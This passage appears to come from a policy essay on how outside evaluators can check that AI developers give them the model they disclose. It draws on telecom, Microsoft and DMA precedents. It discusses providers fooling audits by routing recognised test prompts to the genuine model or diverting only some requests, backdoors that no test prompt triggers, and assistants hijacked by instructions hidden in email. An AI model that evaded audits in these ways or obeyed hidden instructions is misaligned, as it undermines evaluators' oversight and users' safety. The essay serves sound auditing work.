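The difference of 0.07 is about 1.4 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96, so she cannot conclude that the models differ. Two identical models would produce a gap at least this large about 16% of the time.

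But she cannot conclude that they are the same either. The table shows how often the test would miss a real difference.

| True rate of "yes" at the two endpoints | Answers from each | Chance of missing the difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% and 60% | 200 | About 48% |
| 50% and 55% | 200 | About 83% |
| 50% and 55% | 1,600 | About 19% |
| 50% and 53% | 1,600 | About 60% |
| 50% and 51% | 1,600 | About 91% |

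An undisclosed model is much harder to detect when it handles only some of the requests. Suppose the disclosed model answers yes 50% of the time, and the public endpoint runs another model that answers yes 80% of the time. With about 40 answers from each endpoint, an evaluator would catch the substitution four times out of five. If only a tenth of the public requests go to the other model, the public rate drops to 53%, and the evaluator needs about 4,400 answers from each endpoint. In general, cutting the share of diverted requests to a tenth multiplies the number of answers needed by about a hundred.

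Real tests do better than this one because they use many prompts and compare whole passages of text, but the same trade-off applies. A change that affects only a few rare requests, such as a backdoor, may not change the answer to any test prompt.

### Stronger checks and uncooperative providers

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) examines what happens when a provider tries to avoid detection. It found that tests based only on text were poor at detecting subtle changes such as quantization, and providers that swapped the model for only some requests. A provider can also recognize the test prompts and send just those to the genuine model. Comparing the probabilities a model gives to possible next words worked better, but many APIs do not reveal those probabilities, which gives evaluators another reason to ask for grey-box access.

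One response is to make the test look like ordinary use. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu et al., 2025) describes a test that sends each prompt to the API only once. The tester runs a genuine copy of the model many times on the same prompt, scores all the answers, and notes where the API's answer ranks among them. Over many prompts, the ranks should spread evenly if the models are the same, whereas ranks that bunch up at one end show that something has changed.

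Others have tried to make each answer more informative. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts on which a model is almost tied between two next words. Even a slight change to the model can then switch the answer from one word to the other, so a short reply is enough to detect it. An evaluator can use this method to check whether a model has changed since last week without having her own copy, but not to check whether last week's model was the one disclosed.

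Inference verification goes further by checking the computation behind particular answers. A model normally chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly at random. If the provider and the checker agree on the random numbers in advance, a trusted copy of the model should choose almost exactly the same tokens. The checker has to allow for occasional mismatches caused by small differences between chips. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) presents such a method, which could distinguish a heavily quantized model from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

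Most of these methods need a trusted copy of the model. Anyone can download Llama's weights, but only the developer has the weights of a closed model, so an evaluator can usually do no more than compare the endpoint she was given with the public one. A match suggests that the two behave alike on her prompts.

A mismatch can also have legitimate causes. The public endpoint may have a different system prompt or a filter that blocks some replies. An evaluator should therefore first ask for the exact public configuration, run the comparison, and then have the developer lift the safeguards.

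Even this leaves a gap, because tests for dangerous capabilities often use a version without safeguards, like the "railfree" GPT-5.6 Sol that METR received. That version's answers are supposed to differ from the public model's, so if it fails at a hacking task, the evaluator cannot easily tell by comparing outputs whether the public model also lacks the ability or the developer gave her a weaker model.

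Cai and colleagues discuss secure hardware as a possible solution. A special chip can certify which program and weights a machine has loaded, without revealing the weights. With certificates from both endpoints, an evaluator could confirm that they run the same file. For a version without safeguards, the developer would also have to prove how it produced that version from the public model.

### The model nobody listed

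All these methods compare only endpoints that the evaluator already knows about. If a company uses a more capable model internally without disclosing it, every test of the public model can find no discrepancy. The evaluator is then like a test engineer whose documents leave out a whole protocol.

She needs the equivalent of Project Sydney, a list of every model the company has trained or is running, including those it considers outside the scope of her work. The list should come from records the company keeps for its own operations, so that it is independent of the disclosure. The systems that assign computer chips to jobs have to record which jobs ran. Storage systems contain the saved weights, and access logs show which models employees have been using.

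The evaluator can also check the total chip-hours. Suppose a company's chips ran for 100 million hours in a quarter, and the training runs, experiments and services on its list account for 92 million. The other 8 million may be idle time or small experiments, but the company should be able to explain them. This check would probably reveal a large secret training run, but it would be much less likely to reveal a modified copy of a known model, because a little extra training can change a model's behavior while using too few chip-hours to stand out. The evaluator would have to search the stored weights and the access logs to find that copy.

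## Posing as a customer and measuring service over time

A rival with perfect documents for a company's interface can still lose customers if the company answers slowly or loses the rival's orders. American telephone regulators had to check for this in the late 1990s, when local monopolies opened their ordering systems to competitors. New York's regulator had consultants pose as a new telephone company. It also measured the service that real competitors got each month, and adopted a plan under which the monopoly would pay them automatically when that service fell short.

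### Ordering a line from a competitor

The Bell companies ran most of the country's local telephone networks. Under the Telecommunications Act of 1996, a Bell company could sell long-distance service in its home states once it had opened its local networks there to rivals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator, decided state by state whether a company had done so. The FCC had not approved any applications when Bell Atlantic applied for New York in September 1999.

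Suppose a bakery wants to switch from Bell Atlantic to a rival that rents Bell Atlantic's lines. While the owner is on the phone, the rival's salesperson looks up the bakery's current services in Bell Atlantic's records. The rival then sends an electronic order. Bell Atlantic should reply with an acknowledgement, a confirmation or rejection, a notice that the work is done, and finally a notice that it has updated its billing records. If the rival bills the bakery before that last notice arrives, Bell Atlantic may still be billing it too.

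The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (1999) applied two standards to this service. Where Bell Atlantic did the same job for its own customers, it had to serve rivals in "substantially the same time and manner". Some jobs had no equivalent. For example, Bell Atlantic never had to send itself a confirmation. For those jobs, the service had to give an efficient rival "a meaningful opportunity to compete".

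### A telephone company with no customers

New York's regulator hired the consultants KPMG for the test, and Bell Atlantic paid. KPMG acted as the operations department of an imaginary competitor, placing orders, reporting faults and checking bills. Hewlett-Packard acted as the competitor's computer department and built the connection to Bell Atlantic's systems. Over fifteen months KPMG evaluated 855 items. It deliberately put mistakes in some orders and cancelled or changed others partway through. It also tested the ordering interface at 150% of the highest hourly volume Bell Atlantic had reported. In one stress test it sent 15,269 record lookups in four hours.

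KPMG's rule was "test until you pass". When something failed, Bell Atlantic generally changed it and KPMG tested it again. For example, rivals needed a practice version of the ordering system to try out their software. KPMG found that it did not match the live system, so an order that succeeded in practice could fail when placed for a real customer. Bell Atlantic introduced an interim replacement in April 1999. KPMG confirmed that it matched the live system but found that rivals had too little access to it. The permanent version opened on 20 September, more than six weeks after KPMG's final report, so the FCC had to rely largely on Bell Atlantic's own description of it.

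KPMG also found a fault in how technicians handled repairs, unrelated to software. According to the Florida Public Service Commission's *Bell Atlantic New York Section 271 Application*, a summary of the FCC's decision, technicians were closing repair reports while customers still had no service. A technician who found nothing wrong where he had been sent did not check anywhere else.

The logs from KPMG's later test in Massachusetts show how it followed up such faults. KPMG's *Massachusetts Bell Atlantic OSS Test Observations (Deferred)* (2000) describes a retest in which some of the call records that rivals use for billing were incomplete. KPMG kept the entry open, and Bell Atlantic scheduled a fix for the end of June. Another entry, in KPMG's *Massachusetts Bell Atlantic OSS Test Observations* (2000), stayed open until KPMG had read the October repair reports and confirmed that a new process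 was in place. Microsoft's Technical Committee similarly closed its documentation issues after checking the published correction.

In a press release about the New York test, Bell Atlantic counted only 49 "exceptions", KPMG's term for areas of concern, among more than 900 criteria (the FCC's figure is 855, probably because it counted differently). But one exception could be as serious as a practice system that didn't match the live one, so the count is a poor measure of how bad the faults were. Retesting until everything passes is good evidence that the company has fixed the faults the tester found, but much weaker evidence about faults that the tester's orders never triggered.

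The test was also not blind, because KPMG's orders arrived on dedicated circuits and Bell Atlantic knew who owned each one. KPMG therefore accepted only documents that every competitor could get, and watched how Bell Atlantic was treating real competitors at the same time. The state regulator monitored KPMG's calls with Bell Atlantic, and competitors could join conference calls. These precautions made favouritism harder to hide, but they could not stop Bell Atlantic's staff from taking extra care with an order they recognised.

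An imaginary company also has no customers to notice when a line is dead. MCI WorldCom, a long-distance company entering the local market, argued that its own side-by-side testing in New York had found important problems that KPMG's testing would have missed, so it wanted to take part in the Pennsylvania test. The Department of Justice (1999), which advised the FCC, praised KPMG's work but listed several gaps. KPMG had concentrated on the computer systems and had not thoroughly examined orders that Bell Atlantic's staff processed by hand. It had not tested orders for lines that could carry high-speed internet service, and it could not exactly reproduce commercial use.

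### Why the FCC relied on the test

The FCC called KPMG's conclusions "persuasive evidence" that the systems were ready, but it considered actual commercial use even better evidence. That use grew in 1999, when rivals' monthly orders for parts of Bell Atlantic's network rose from 8,612 in January to 69,791 in September. Over the summer, the share of confirmations and rejections that Bell Atlantic sent on time rose from 88% to about 94%.

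KPMG's test and live use differed on an important measure, the share of orders processed without manual work by Bell Atlantic staff. In the test, the share was more than 99% of eligible orders for a complete rented line. In live use, it was about 59% of all orders for network parts in August and 63% in September. These rates are not directly comparable, because the live figures include complicated orders that Bell Atlantic had always meant its staff to handle.

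The FCC attributed much of the remaining gap to the rivals. Some rivals had only 1% of their orders for complete rented lines processed automatically, while others had 83%, although they all used the same system. The state regulator attributed more than 30% of the failures to rivals' mistakes. Blaming the rivals is reasonable for the worst performers, but it leaves up to 70% of the failures unexplained.

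Several parties warned the FCC before it decided on Bell Atlantic's application to sell long-distance service. MCI WorldCom (1999) predicted that growing volumes would overwhelm the staff who processed orders by hand. The Department of Justice wanted Bell Atlantic to fix the remaining problems before it entered the market. AT&T complained that acknowledgements of its orders had got worse in September, but the FCC set that complaint aside in a footnote because it had never required acknowledgements. The FCC approved the application in December 1999, and Bell Atlantic began selling long-distance service on 5 January 2000.

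### The lost orders

On 7 February the FCC opened an investigation into lost and mishandled orders. The FCC's *Order* (2000), which settled the case a month later, states how many orders rivals had sent Bell Atlantic trouble reports about.

| Period | Orders in trouble reports | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 1999 | 33,000 | 1,100 |
| December 1999 | 60,000 | About 1,900 |
| January 2000 | More than 86,000 | About 2,800 |
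| 1–11 February 2000 | 48,000 | About 4,400 |

The total is about 227,000 orders, though some may have appeared in more than one report. In many of these cases the rival didn't know whether Bell Atlantic had received the order, rejected it or connected the customer. According to Channel Futures' *Bell Atlantic's OSS Problems Spill Out of N.Y*, Bell Atlantic took staff and money from its operations in three other states to deal with the problems, and testing in those states was delayed.

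The trouble had started before the approval, but the FCC's procedure generally excluded new facts from after the October deadline for comments, so the FCC did not consider the 33,000 orders in November. Such a deadline stops a company from fixing weaknesses in its application while the regulator is reading it. But it also makes the regulator rely on old evidence, which here was two months old in a market where order volumes had grown eightfold since January.

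Bell Atlantic (2000) announced on 7 March that it had fixed what it called software problems. If software was to blame, the failure differed somewhat from the one MCI WorldCom had predicted. The FCC thought the changes might be working but had no data showing that the improvement would last.

Under the settlement, Bell Atlantic paid $3 million without admitting a violation and agreed to report three new measures each week: how quickly it resolved complaints about missing notices, sent confirmations or rejections, and updated its billing records after finishing an order. If the average of the three fell below 90% for two weeks in a row, it would owe another $4 million, then $8 million after a third week and $12 million after a fourth. It could avoid these payments if it stopped signing up new long-distance customers.

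Bell Atlantic could have scored 100%, 100% and 70% on the three measures and owed nothing, because the average would still have been 90%. The FCC evidently saw this weakness, because it did not let the agreement end until each measure had stayed at 90% or more for several weeks.

### Continuing measurement and automatic payments

Besides the test, New York's regulator required Bell Atlantic to report 152 measures of its service every month, 122 of which could trigger payments. If Bell Atlantic missed a standard, the affected rivals would get a credit on their bills without having to sue or prove a loss. The regulator's staff recalculated the results from Bell Atlantic's raw data, and Bell Atlantic could not pass the cost of the credits on to its customers.

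The plan put up to $269 million a year at risk, which the FCC compared with the $743 million Bell Atlantic earned from local service in New York in 1998. MCI WorldCom estimated that Bell Atlantic could gain more than $600 million a year from bad service and wanted the penalties to match that amount. The FCC replied that the penalties did not have to deter Bell Atlantic on their own, since the company also faced antitrust suits and could lose its permission to sell long-distance service.

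The plan had an advantage over a court case, because a small competitor may go out of business before it wins in court. But the plan could only pay for failures that someone had thought to measure. A measure of how fast notices arrive will miss the ones that never arrive, unless it counts every order that rivals sent. The FCC had to add new measures in March 2000, which suggests that the existing ones did not detect lost orders well.

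When a measurement is taken also matters. Bell Atlantic timed record lookups with two programs it called robots. The programs sent the same kinds of request through the route the company's own staff used and the route its rivals used, with at least ten requests of each kind every hour, day and night. The standard for most lookups allowed rivals' requests four extra seconds for security checks and translation between systems.

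The published averages covered only weekdays from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. MCI WorldCom complained that one kind of lookup took 10 to 15 seconds during the day and 20 to 40 seconds between 6 and 9 p.m. The FCC was not convinced, because the delay could have arisen in MCI WorldCom's own computers. The robots were still running in the evening, so publishing their evening results would have been an easy way to check where the delay arose.

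### The modified z statistic

Even if Bell Atlantic treated everyone alike, rivals' customers would wait slightly longer in some months by chance. New York therefore used a statistical test that the rivals had proposed and Bell Atlantic had accepted. For waiting times, the formula is:

z = (m₁ − m₂) / (s₁ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average waits of Bell Atlantic's own customers and of rivals' customers, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of orders in each group, and s₁ is the standard deviation of the first group's waits. A negative score means that rivals' customers waited longer. A score below −1.645 counts as a real difference, because equal treatment would produce a score that low only 5% of the time.

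The FCC's own figures for August 1999 provide an example. They cover orders for complete rented lines that did not need a technician's visit.

- Bell Atlantic's customers waited 1.07 days on average, with a standard deviation of 2.35 days, over 25,270 orders.
- Rivals' customers waited 1.74 days on average, over 5,757 orders.
- The square root of 1/25,270 + 1/5,757 is about 0.0146, and multiplying it by 2.35 gives 0.0343.
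- The difference in waits is −0.67 days, so z = −0.67 / 0.0343, or about −19.5.

Chance does not plausibly explain a score that low, but the test cannot identify the cause. Bell Atlantic argued that some rivals had requested later dates and used the wrong code, and that their customers ordered services that took longer to set up. The FCC had already corrected for both explanations in calculating the 1.74 days, and a gap of roughly half a day remained in each of the three months it examined. It nevertheless gave the waiting-time data little weight and accepted that discrimination did not cause the gap, which was generous to Bell Atlantic given how much its explanations left unaccounted for.

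The test is "modified" in that it uses only Bell Atlantic's standard deviation. A standard z-test also includes the variation in rivals' waits, so a company could make the difference in averages look less significant by giving rivals erratic service, with some very long waits. Erratic service to rivals doesn't have this effect in the modified test.

The result also depends heavily on the number of orders. If a new competitor had placed only 30 orders in August and its customers had waited the same 1.74 days, the score would have been about −1.56, and Bell Atlantic would have passed. With the full 5,757 orders, Bell Atlantic would have failed over a difference of less than an hour and a half. It could therefore fail because of a delay too small for customers to notice, or pass even though a small competitor was losing business.

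False alarms are unavoidable when a regulator applies the test many times. If all 122 measures in the payment plan had used it, about six would have failed every month even if treatment had been equal. AT&T proposed a less strict threshold, which would have caught more real discrimination but raised more false alarms. The FCC found that AT&T had not supplied enough evidence to justify the change.

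### How an average hides bad service

Suppose Bell Atlantic's own customers wait five days on average, with a standard deviation of two days, over 10,000 orders. Rivals place 1,000 orders for their customers, 950 of whom wait 4.75 days and 50 of whom wait ten. The rivals' average is 5.01 days and the score is about −0.2, so Bell Atlantic passes easily even though 50 of the rivals' customers waited twice as long as its own customers do on average.

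If those 50 customers all belong to one small company, that company may not survive. Its orders would score about −17.6 if tested separately. Several competitors objected that the New York plan combined too many results and would not deter Bell Atlantic from singling out a single competitor. The FCC was still confident that the plan would detect poor performance.

A regulator can also count long waits directly. If 2% of Bell Atlantic's customers and 5% of rivals' customers wait more than nine days, the version of the test for percentages gives a score of about −6.5. Separate results for each company and a count of the longest waits would together have answered most of the objection, but running more tests also produces more false alarms.

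### UK open banking

Britain later required banks to open their systems in a similar way. In 2017 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered the nine largest providers of current accounts to build standard APIs. With a customer's permission, other companies can use these APIs to read her account data or make payments from her account. For example, a budgeting app can show her balances at three banks on one screen.

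The body that the banks had to set up and fund wrote the technical standard and provided conformance tests. A conformance test sends requests to a bank's interface and checks that the replies have the form the standard requires. Unlike KPMG's orders, the tests are cheap to repeat, and every bank takes the same ones. But they mainly show that the interface follows the standard on the day of the test, so a bank can pass even if its interface fails at other times.

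For that reason the rules on payment services also require banks to monitor the interface while it is in use. Every quarter, banks must publish statistics on the availability and performance of both the interface for outside companies and the website or app that their own customers use. Anyone can then compare the two, which was not possible with most of Bell Atlantic's monthly reports to the regulator. The rules also treat five requests in a row without a reply within 30 seconds as a sign of an outage.

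Like the telephone averages, these statistics can hide bad service. An interface that is available 99.5% of the time is down for about 3.6 hours in a 30-day month, and customers care a great deal whether that happens at night or on payday. If 99% of requests take 0.3 seconds and the rest take 30 seconds, the average is only 0.6 seconds, even though most people would give up on the slow requests.

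Five of the nine banks were not fully ready by the January 2018 deadline. The CMA issued directions, which are binding instructions on what a bank must do and by when. Directions suit a bank that is late with a large project, because they can set a date for each missing part. They are a slow response to an interface that keeps failing, and they don't compensate the budgeting app for the customers it loses in the meantime. New York's bill credits were better designed for that problem.

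### Blind accounts for AI evaluators

An evaluator who tests a model through an endpoint the developer provides is in KPMG's position, because the developer knows which requests are hers. It could give her a more cautious configuration than customers get, or fix problems on her endpoint before fixing them for customers. She can check for this by opening ordinary customer accounts that the developer can't connect to her and sending the same requests through those accounts and her endpoint.

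The accounts need separate payment details and network addresses, and the tester should open them well before the test. Her requests can also reveal her, especially if they come from a well-known benchmark or arrive by the thousand at midnight, so she should mix them with everyday questions and spread them over several days. She should send each pair of requests at about the same time, with the same settings and instructions, or she may mistake the effects of heavy traffic for unequal treatment.

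| What she compares | What a difference could mean | A harmless explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusals | Her endpoint has stricter or looser safeguards | Different standing instructions to the model |
| Rate limits | She cannot run enough tests to find rare behaviour | The customer account is on a more expensive plan |
| Speed | Her requests have lower priority or run on different equipment | Distance from the data centre |
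| Version | She is testing a model that customers no longer use | The developer is introducing an update gradually |
| Tools | Her model cannot search the web or run code, so it looks less capable | The tools belong to the app and not to the API |

Statistical tests of whether two endpoints run the same model help with the version, but not with the rest of the table.

Rate limits can determine what a test finds. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 2,000 runs, and an evaluator has three days to test it. She has about a 97% chance of seeing the behavior at least once if she can do 100 runs an hour, but only about a 30% chance if she is limited to ten.

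She should also keep some accounts running after her report is out. Bell Atlantic's worst failures came after it had won approval, when it had less incentive to impress the regulator. Sending the same requests every week would show whether refusals had fallen or the model had changed since the evaluation. She should record every request she sends, so that timeouts and empty replies count as failures instead of being left out of the average.

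An evaluator who uses a few accounts may not detect treatment that affects only some customers. If a developer gives 5% of accounts a weaker model, there is about a 36% chance that none of 20 randomly chosen accounts gets it. With 59 accounts, the chance falls below 5%.

Blind accounts work much less well for the most dangerous requests. An unknown customer who repeatedly asks for help with a cyberattack looks exactly like an attacker, so a responsible developer should close the account. How quickly it does so is useful evidence about its safeguards, but the evaluator then needs another account. She also needs advance permission, because the developer's terms may forbid such tests. The developer can agree to the practice without learning which accounts are hers, and a regulator or other third party can hold the list in case of a dispute.

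### Where parity with customers is the wrong standard

A developer could treat evaluators exactly as it treats customers and still make most tests for dangerous capabilities impossible, because customers do not get helpful-only versions, raw reasoning or early checkpoints. Evaluators also cannot use a blind account to learn about a model that the company uses only internally.

An outside evaluator needs two comparisons. For the public product, posing as a customer through blind accounts should show whether the model she tested behaves like the one customers use. For deeper access, the natural comparison is with the developer's own safety staff, as Apollo Research has proposed. She can't pose as an employee, but the developer can record how long outside evaluators and its safety staff each wait for a copy of a model or for computing time, and let an independent party check the records.

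The modified z statistic will rarely settle that comparison, because evaluators make too few requests. Suppose safety staff wait two days on average, with a standard deviation of three days, over 400 requests, and evaluators wait three days on average over 15 requests. The score is only about −1.3. New York's plan used the z-test only for samples of 30 or more, and other tests for smaller ones. But no test can be very informative with only 15 requests, and an extra day per request is serious for an evaluator who has three days in total.

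A fixed deadline would work better. New York used fixed deadlines where Bell Atlantic's service to its own customers offered no comparison. For most orders that staff handled by hand, Bell Atlantic had to send 95% of confirmations and rejections within 24 hours. A developer could similarly promise to answer 95% of evaluators' requests within one working day. With only 15 requests, a single late answer would break that promise, so when there are few requests, it is simpler to set a maximum wait for each one and extend the evaluation by the length of any delay.

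## Conditions attached to access

A company can hand over complete documents and still keep rivals out through the contract that comes with them. The contract determines who may read the documents, what they may build and how much they pay. The European Commission's 2004 order allowed Microsoft to set only "reasonable and non-discriminatory" conditions, and the two sides argued until October 2007 about what that meant.

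### Microsoft's first contracts

The order also required Microsoft to let interested companies inspect the documents before buying a licence. In January 2005 Microsoft offered one contract for inspection and another for developing products. The European Commission objected to both in March and described its objections in its decision that November.

The inspection contract gave a company only eight hours with the documents and barred engineers who took part from working on communications protocols for the following year. A company needed protocol experts to assess the documents competently, so it lost their work in that field for a year whether or not it bought the licence.

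The development contract had other obstacles:

- Companies could not choose narrowly enough which documents to license. The Commission called this an "all-in-one licence". A company that wanted to make only print servers might have had to pay for much more than printing.
- Microsoft did not license its patents separately from the documents.
- Licensees could develop and sell their products only in Europe, although most server software sells worldwide.
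- Licensees could not publish the source code of any software that used the protocols, which shut out open-source projects such as Samba.

Microsoft replied that it was already complying in full, but it changed most of these terms within three months. By June 2005 it offered inspections of three or thirty days, separate licences for patents and documents, and worldwide rights. It also divided the protocols into smaller groups, and by October a company could license any of 18 "scenarios" individually. Microsoft gave up the old terms so quickly that they probably had not been necessary.

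Microsoft held out much longer on open source because it was concerned that published code would reveal the specifications to people who had not paid for them. The Commission replied in a letter of 1 June 2005 that, if the court upheld the 2004 order, Microsoft would have to allow publication of code for any protocol that contained no invention that was new and involved an inventive step. Microsoft then drafted a contract amendment that would apply only if the Commission won outright on this issue in court.

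### The Commission's test

The November 2005 decision also explained how the Commission would judge any condition, including ones that Microsoft had not thought of yet.

1. The Commission asks whether the condition could limit rivals' ability to offer compatible products, discourage them from trying, or stop the products from becoming serious competition.
2. If it could, Microsoft must name the legitimate interest that the condition protects.
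3. Microsoft must explain why the condition is necessary to protect that interest, and why it is proportionate.
4. The Commission weighs the interest against the public interest in making the order work. It also takes into account that a dominant company has a special responsibility towards competition.

Microsoft barred engineers who inspected its documents from working on communications protocols for one year, which clearly discouraged inspection. Microsoft had a legitimate interest in protecting its trade secrets, because an engineer could read the documents, decline the licence and use what she remembered. But the inspections took place at Microsoft's facility under a contract that allowed use of the documents for evaluation only. Microsoft would have had to show why these safeguards were not enough, and why the ban had to cover all work on communications protocols rather than only work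 on products that compete with Windows servers.

Most conditions fail at the third step. Almost any company can name a legitimate interest, but showing that no milder condition would protect it is much harder.

### Paying for innovation or for market power

The argument over royalties lasted longest. In October 2005 Microsoft charged licensees 8.5% of their net revenue from the product for all the documents and patents, with a fee of at least $50 and at most $950 per server. The documents alone cost 4.25%, with a minimum of $25 and a maximum of $475.

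Microsoft's Windows Server 2003 Standard Edition cost $999 with licences for five users. A rival selling software at the same price would have owed a royalty of about $85 for the full package. But many companies sold software and hardware together, and the percentage applied to the price of the whole machine. On any server costing $11,176 or more, the royalty reached $950. The rival would have paid almost as much for the rules of communication as a customer paid for Microsoft's server product, and would still have had to write the software.

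Companies that the Commission consulted called the rates "crippling" and "extravagantly high". Their complaints are weak evidence because they wanted a lower price, but the $950 figure comes from Microsoft's own price list.

Deciding what would be reasonable was harder. Suppose Microsoft's login request puts the user's name before the password. The reverse order would have worked equally well, so the choice has no technical merit. A rival would still pay a lot to learn the order, because without it no Windows PC can log in to the rival's server. The Commission called this kind of value "strategic value". It comes from Microsoft's market power, and the 2004 decision did not let Microsoft charge for it.

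In May 2005 Microsoft added pricing principles to its contracts. The price had to leave licensees able to build products "in a commercially practicable manner". From the rest of the principles, the Commission derived three conditions for charging more than a nominal amount:

- Microsoft created the protocol itself. If it merely uses a public standard, it is telling the licensee only which standard it uses, and the right price for that is zero.
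- The protocol is innovative, meaning that it would not have been obvious to someone skilled in the field.
- The price is in line with what the market pays for comparable technology, after removing any part of that price that reflects dominance.

Microsoft had to prove that its protocols were innovative. In February 2005 it sent the Commission a table of improvements that rivals could make using the documents, but no technical evidence that the documents described the technology behind those improvements. OTR, the Commission's first technical consultants, examined the protocol that Microsoft defended in most detail, which servers use to copy the directory of users and permissions to each other. They reported that it lacked innovative features. TAEUS later examined this protocol and two others that Microsoft considered among its most innovative, while the monitoring trustee, Neil Barrett,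 looked for comparable technologies and their prices. Microsoft answered with reports from accountants and five computer scientists.

According to its 2008 decision on the royalties, the European Commission also asked IBM, Oracle, Quest and Sun what it would cost to build a fully compatible server, how many they could sell and at what price. Barrett and TAEUS used a hypothetical business plan to study whether a licensee could make money. This was a useful addition because a plan that loses money at the proposed royalty is fairly clear evidence that few companies will sign a license, whereas experts can argue indefinitely about whether a protocol is clever.

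In March 2007 Microsoft asked the Commission to name the exact rates that would comply. The Commission refused, saying its job was to check Microsoft's prices, not to set them. Microsoft had some reason to complain, since it faced penalties for missing a figure the Commission would not specify. But it could have avoided most of the guesswork by charging a nominal fee wherever it could not demonstrate any innovation.

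The table shows the rates for all the protocols together.

| Date | Documents only | Patents only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 2005 | 6.4% | 6.4% | 8.5% |
| October 2005 | 4.25% | 5.53% | 8.5% |
| August 2006 | At least 30% lower | At least 30% lower | At least 30% lower |
| May 2007 (sales in Europe) | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1% |
| October 2007 | €10,000, paid once | 0.4% | €10,000 plus 0.4% |

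A company that sold 1,000 servers a year at $10,000 each would have owed $425,000 a year for the documents under the October 2005 rates. Two years later, it would have paid a single flat fee of €10,000. The flat fee also suited open-source projects much better, because a project that lets anyone copy its software cannot count the copies and pay at least $25 for each.

The timing suggests that Microsoft responded more to legal pressure than to the arguments about innovation. It offered the 1% rate six weeks after the Commission formally accused it of overcharging. The flat fee came a month after the Court of First Instance upheld most of the 2004 decision.

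No company had signed a development licence with Microsoft by November 2005. High royalties probably contributed, as did documents that nobody could build a server from. Quest signed in March 2007, before Microsoft offered the 1% rate, so the earlier royalty did not deter everyone. Xandros, ONStor and Juniper had signed by late May.

Microsoft challenged the 2008 decision, which had found its prices before 22 October 2007 unreasonable. In June 2012 the General Court, formerly the Court of First Instance, upheld the decision almost entirely. It accepted that the Commission could use innovation to separate the value of the technology from the value of Microsoft's market power. It reduced the penalty slightly because the letter of June 2005 had in effect let Microsoft keep its ban on open-source distribution until the 2007 judgment. An authority that tolerates a condition while a case is pending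 may therefore be unable to punish the firm for it afterwards.

### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act is an EU law for very large online platforms, called gatekeepers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free access to the operating system features that its own products use, so there is no royalty to dispute. The gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" to protect the integrity of the system, but must justify them. This is similar to the 2005 test, except that the law specifies in advance which interest the measures may protect.

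In March 2025 the Commission issued two decisions that told Apple how to comply. One covered the iPhone features that let watches, headphones and other devices work with the phone, and the other covered Apple's procedure for handling developers' requests for access. Apple had to provide better documentation of features not yet open to outsiders, follow a more predictable timetable and give reasons when it refused. These rules address ways of defeating a request without openly rejecting it, such as leaving developers unaware that a feature exists or responding so late that even approval may be useless.

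Apple objected mainly on privacy and security grounds. In December 2024 it had said that Meta had made 15 requests for access, and warned that granting them all could let Meta's apps read users' messages and emails and see their calls. It later complained that companies wanted the contents of users' notifications and the list of Wi-Fi networks their phones had joined.

*Keeping the Gate* (2026), a Wolters Kluwer legal commentary, quotes the Commission's answers from the Apple decision. The Commission argued that legislators had considered cybersecurity and data protection as justifications but had chosen integrity alone. It also said that Apple could not decide for itself which companies deserved access. It rejected distrust as a reason for restricting outsiders, because trust is a subjective judgement that nobody else can verify.

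The point about trust is convincing, because a gatekeeper could exclude any competitor if distrust were a sufficient reason. The narrow reading of integrity is less satisfying, because a user whose messages leak to an advertiser is worse off even if her phone's software is intact. Other laws protect her data, but they mostly apply after the company has received it.

Apple challenged the March 2025 interoperability decisions in court. In a separate case, the General Court ruled on 8 July 2026 to uphold the Commission's designation of Apple as a gatekeeper for its App Store and iOS, the iPhone's operating system, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). Apple's duty to open up iOS depends on that designation, so a defeat for the Commission would have undermined the March 2025 decisions. The ruling does not settle whether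 the contents of those decisions are lawful, and Apple could still appeal it on points of law.

### Google's certification scheme

The Commission opened similar proceedings on Google in January 2026 and issued two binding decisions on 16 July. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that rival AI assistants must get equal access to Android phone features. For example, a user should be able to wake her preferred assistant by voice and have it book a taxi through another app. The second decision requires Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines, including AI chatbots that offer search, and includes a pricing formula, which Microsoft never got.

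Google strongly opposed both decisions. It argued that giving outside apps deep permissions would bypass the phone's security protections (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*), and warned that sensitive data could reach third parties (TechCentral.ie, *EU forces Google to open up Android and its search engine*).

The Commission accepted part of this. Before sharing search data with a company, Google may check whether doing so poses serious cybersecurity or data protection risks. On Android, the final decision covers twelve of the thirteen features in the April draft, but assistants must be certified under a new scheme to use five of them. These five let an assistant search the data apps store on the phone, follow what the user is doing, take actions inside other apps, operate them as a person would, and control the phone's settings. Google,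 or a body that Google approves, decides which assistants qualify.

Wolters Kluwer argues that this contradicts the Apple decision, and it has a good case. Google competes with the assistants it will certify. It also appoints the body that hears appeals and can suspend an assistant when it has consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm to users. One criterion is that an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". Outsiders can't test that the way they can test whether an interface returns the right reply.

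Some screening is still probably justified. An assistant that can operate other apps could empty a bank account if it obeyed an instruction hidden in an email. A headphone maker that wants faster pairing poses no comparable danger. But an independent certifier with published tests would protect users equally well, so it is hard to see why Google's control of the screening is strictly necessary.

The final decision also made outside checking harder. The draft had required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports. The final text requires this automatically only for the final report on each feature, and for the others only if the Commission asks. In several places, the Commission replaced a duty to provide a particular API with a duty to provide the same ability by some means. This gives Google flexibility, but a developer who finds that something does not work has a less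 specific requirement to cite.

The changes to Android start in July 2027, according to the Commission's announcement. Wolters Kluwer gives August 2027 as the start date and August 2028 for the always-listening wake word.

### The security risks of letting evaluators in

AI developers have better security arguments than Microsoft had, so a test of the conditions they set for access should start with the real risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including evaluators and staff of AI developers. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published the report with support from Google.

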